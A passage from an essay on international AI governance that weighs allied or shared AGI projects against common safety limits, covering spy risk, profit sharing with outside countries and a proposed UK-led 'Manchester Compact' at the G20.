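Foreign shareholding may do more to reduce rivalry than to protect victims. A Chinese official with money in an American company has less reason to want its data centres sabotaged, and a country that shares in the profits loses less if it comes second in the race. In the race model, that would mean lower enmity and more safety. Bostrom admits that foreign shareholding would not at present persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, though it might make them hurry less.

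### Outsiders, spies and delay

An AGI project run by an alliance could frighten the countries it leaves out more than one run by the United States alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI project became powerful enough to rule the world. Other countries could try to restrain a single state by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain. Belfield thinks allies would reassure China by making a secret attack less likely, but his proposed project would keep China from buying the best chips. China might reasonably see this as a larger group trying to hold it back.

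Forethought proposes that the project give outsiders a share of its profits and promise not to violate their sovereignty. If the project made $1 trillion a year, the 10% set aside for countries that stayed out of the race would come to about $12 for each person in the world, while the American share would come to about $1,500 per American. Outsiders would also get cheap access to some models, which could be worth much more. But the project would have overwhelming military power, so the promise would hold only as long as its members were willing to keep it.

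Forethought argues that the project needn't include everyone, because going from one ruler to 100 million voters is a far bigger step than going from a few hundred million to 8 billion. This reasoning is sensible for avoiding dictatorship but not for counting deaths, because expanding to 8 billion still adds billions of possible victims. Forethought also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. A project with more members might therefore cover more people and still be more likely to end in authoritarian rule.

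Each new member also gives spies another way in. If each member independently had a 2% chance per year of letting someone steal the model, the yearly chance of theft would be 17% with nine members and 40% with 25. Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, although several Americans also spied for the Soviets. Belfield would put American security agencies in charge of the site, and points out that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies. Splitting the encryption key would help protect a stored model, but the project would have to decrypt the model to use it.

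Agreement also takes time. Intelsat's founders signed their first agreement two years after Congress passed the law that led to it, and they did so partly by keeping the group small and postponing the hardest questions. The permanent agreement took another four years to negotiate and bring into force. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. That would be too late if the crisis killed everyone.

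### Common limits instead of common ownership

Governments could leave AI projects with their present owners and agree on what all of them must do. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain would try to negotiate when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

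- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

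The G20 includes the United States, China, India, the European Union and the African Union. Counting all the countries in those two unions, it represents nearly 80% of the world's people, compared with 17% for the United States and its treaty allies. It also includes the governments whose projects matter most. Suppose an American project and a Chinese project each add a 1% risk of catastrophe. If an allied project replaced the American one and carried half the risk, the total would fall from about 2% to 1.5%. If both existing projects accepted limits that halved their risk, the total would fall to 1%.

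An international agreement on AI works only if the United States and China both accept its limits and keep to them. Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both countries on board. Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker between countries since at least September, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). But Britain has little to offer either power in return for slowing down, apart from its institute's expertise in testing models. It has also put the international agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it may be asking others to accept rules it has not yet made law at home.

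The announcement contains no cap on computing power, no speed limit and no penalties. Its most useful parts may be incident reports and independent checks, because reciprocity depends on each country being able to see what the others are doing. A joint project could help. Belfield points out that it would have to tell its own members when a training run was starting and how much computing power it would use, and could pass some of that information to China without revealing how the model worked.

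The compact's four aims refer to "developers", and Burnham has been discussing them with the heads of private companies. A government that owned its laboratory would be a developer too, and negotiators would have to decide whether foreign experts could inspect that laboratory. A government can order a private company to admit inspectors, but nobody can give that order to the United States or China.
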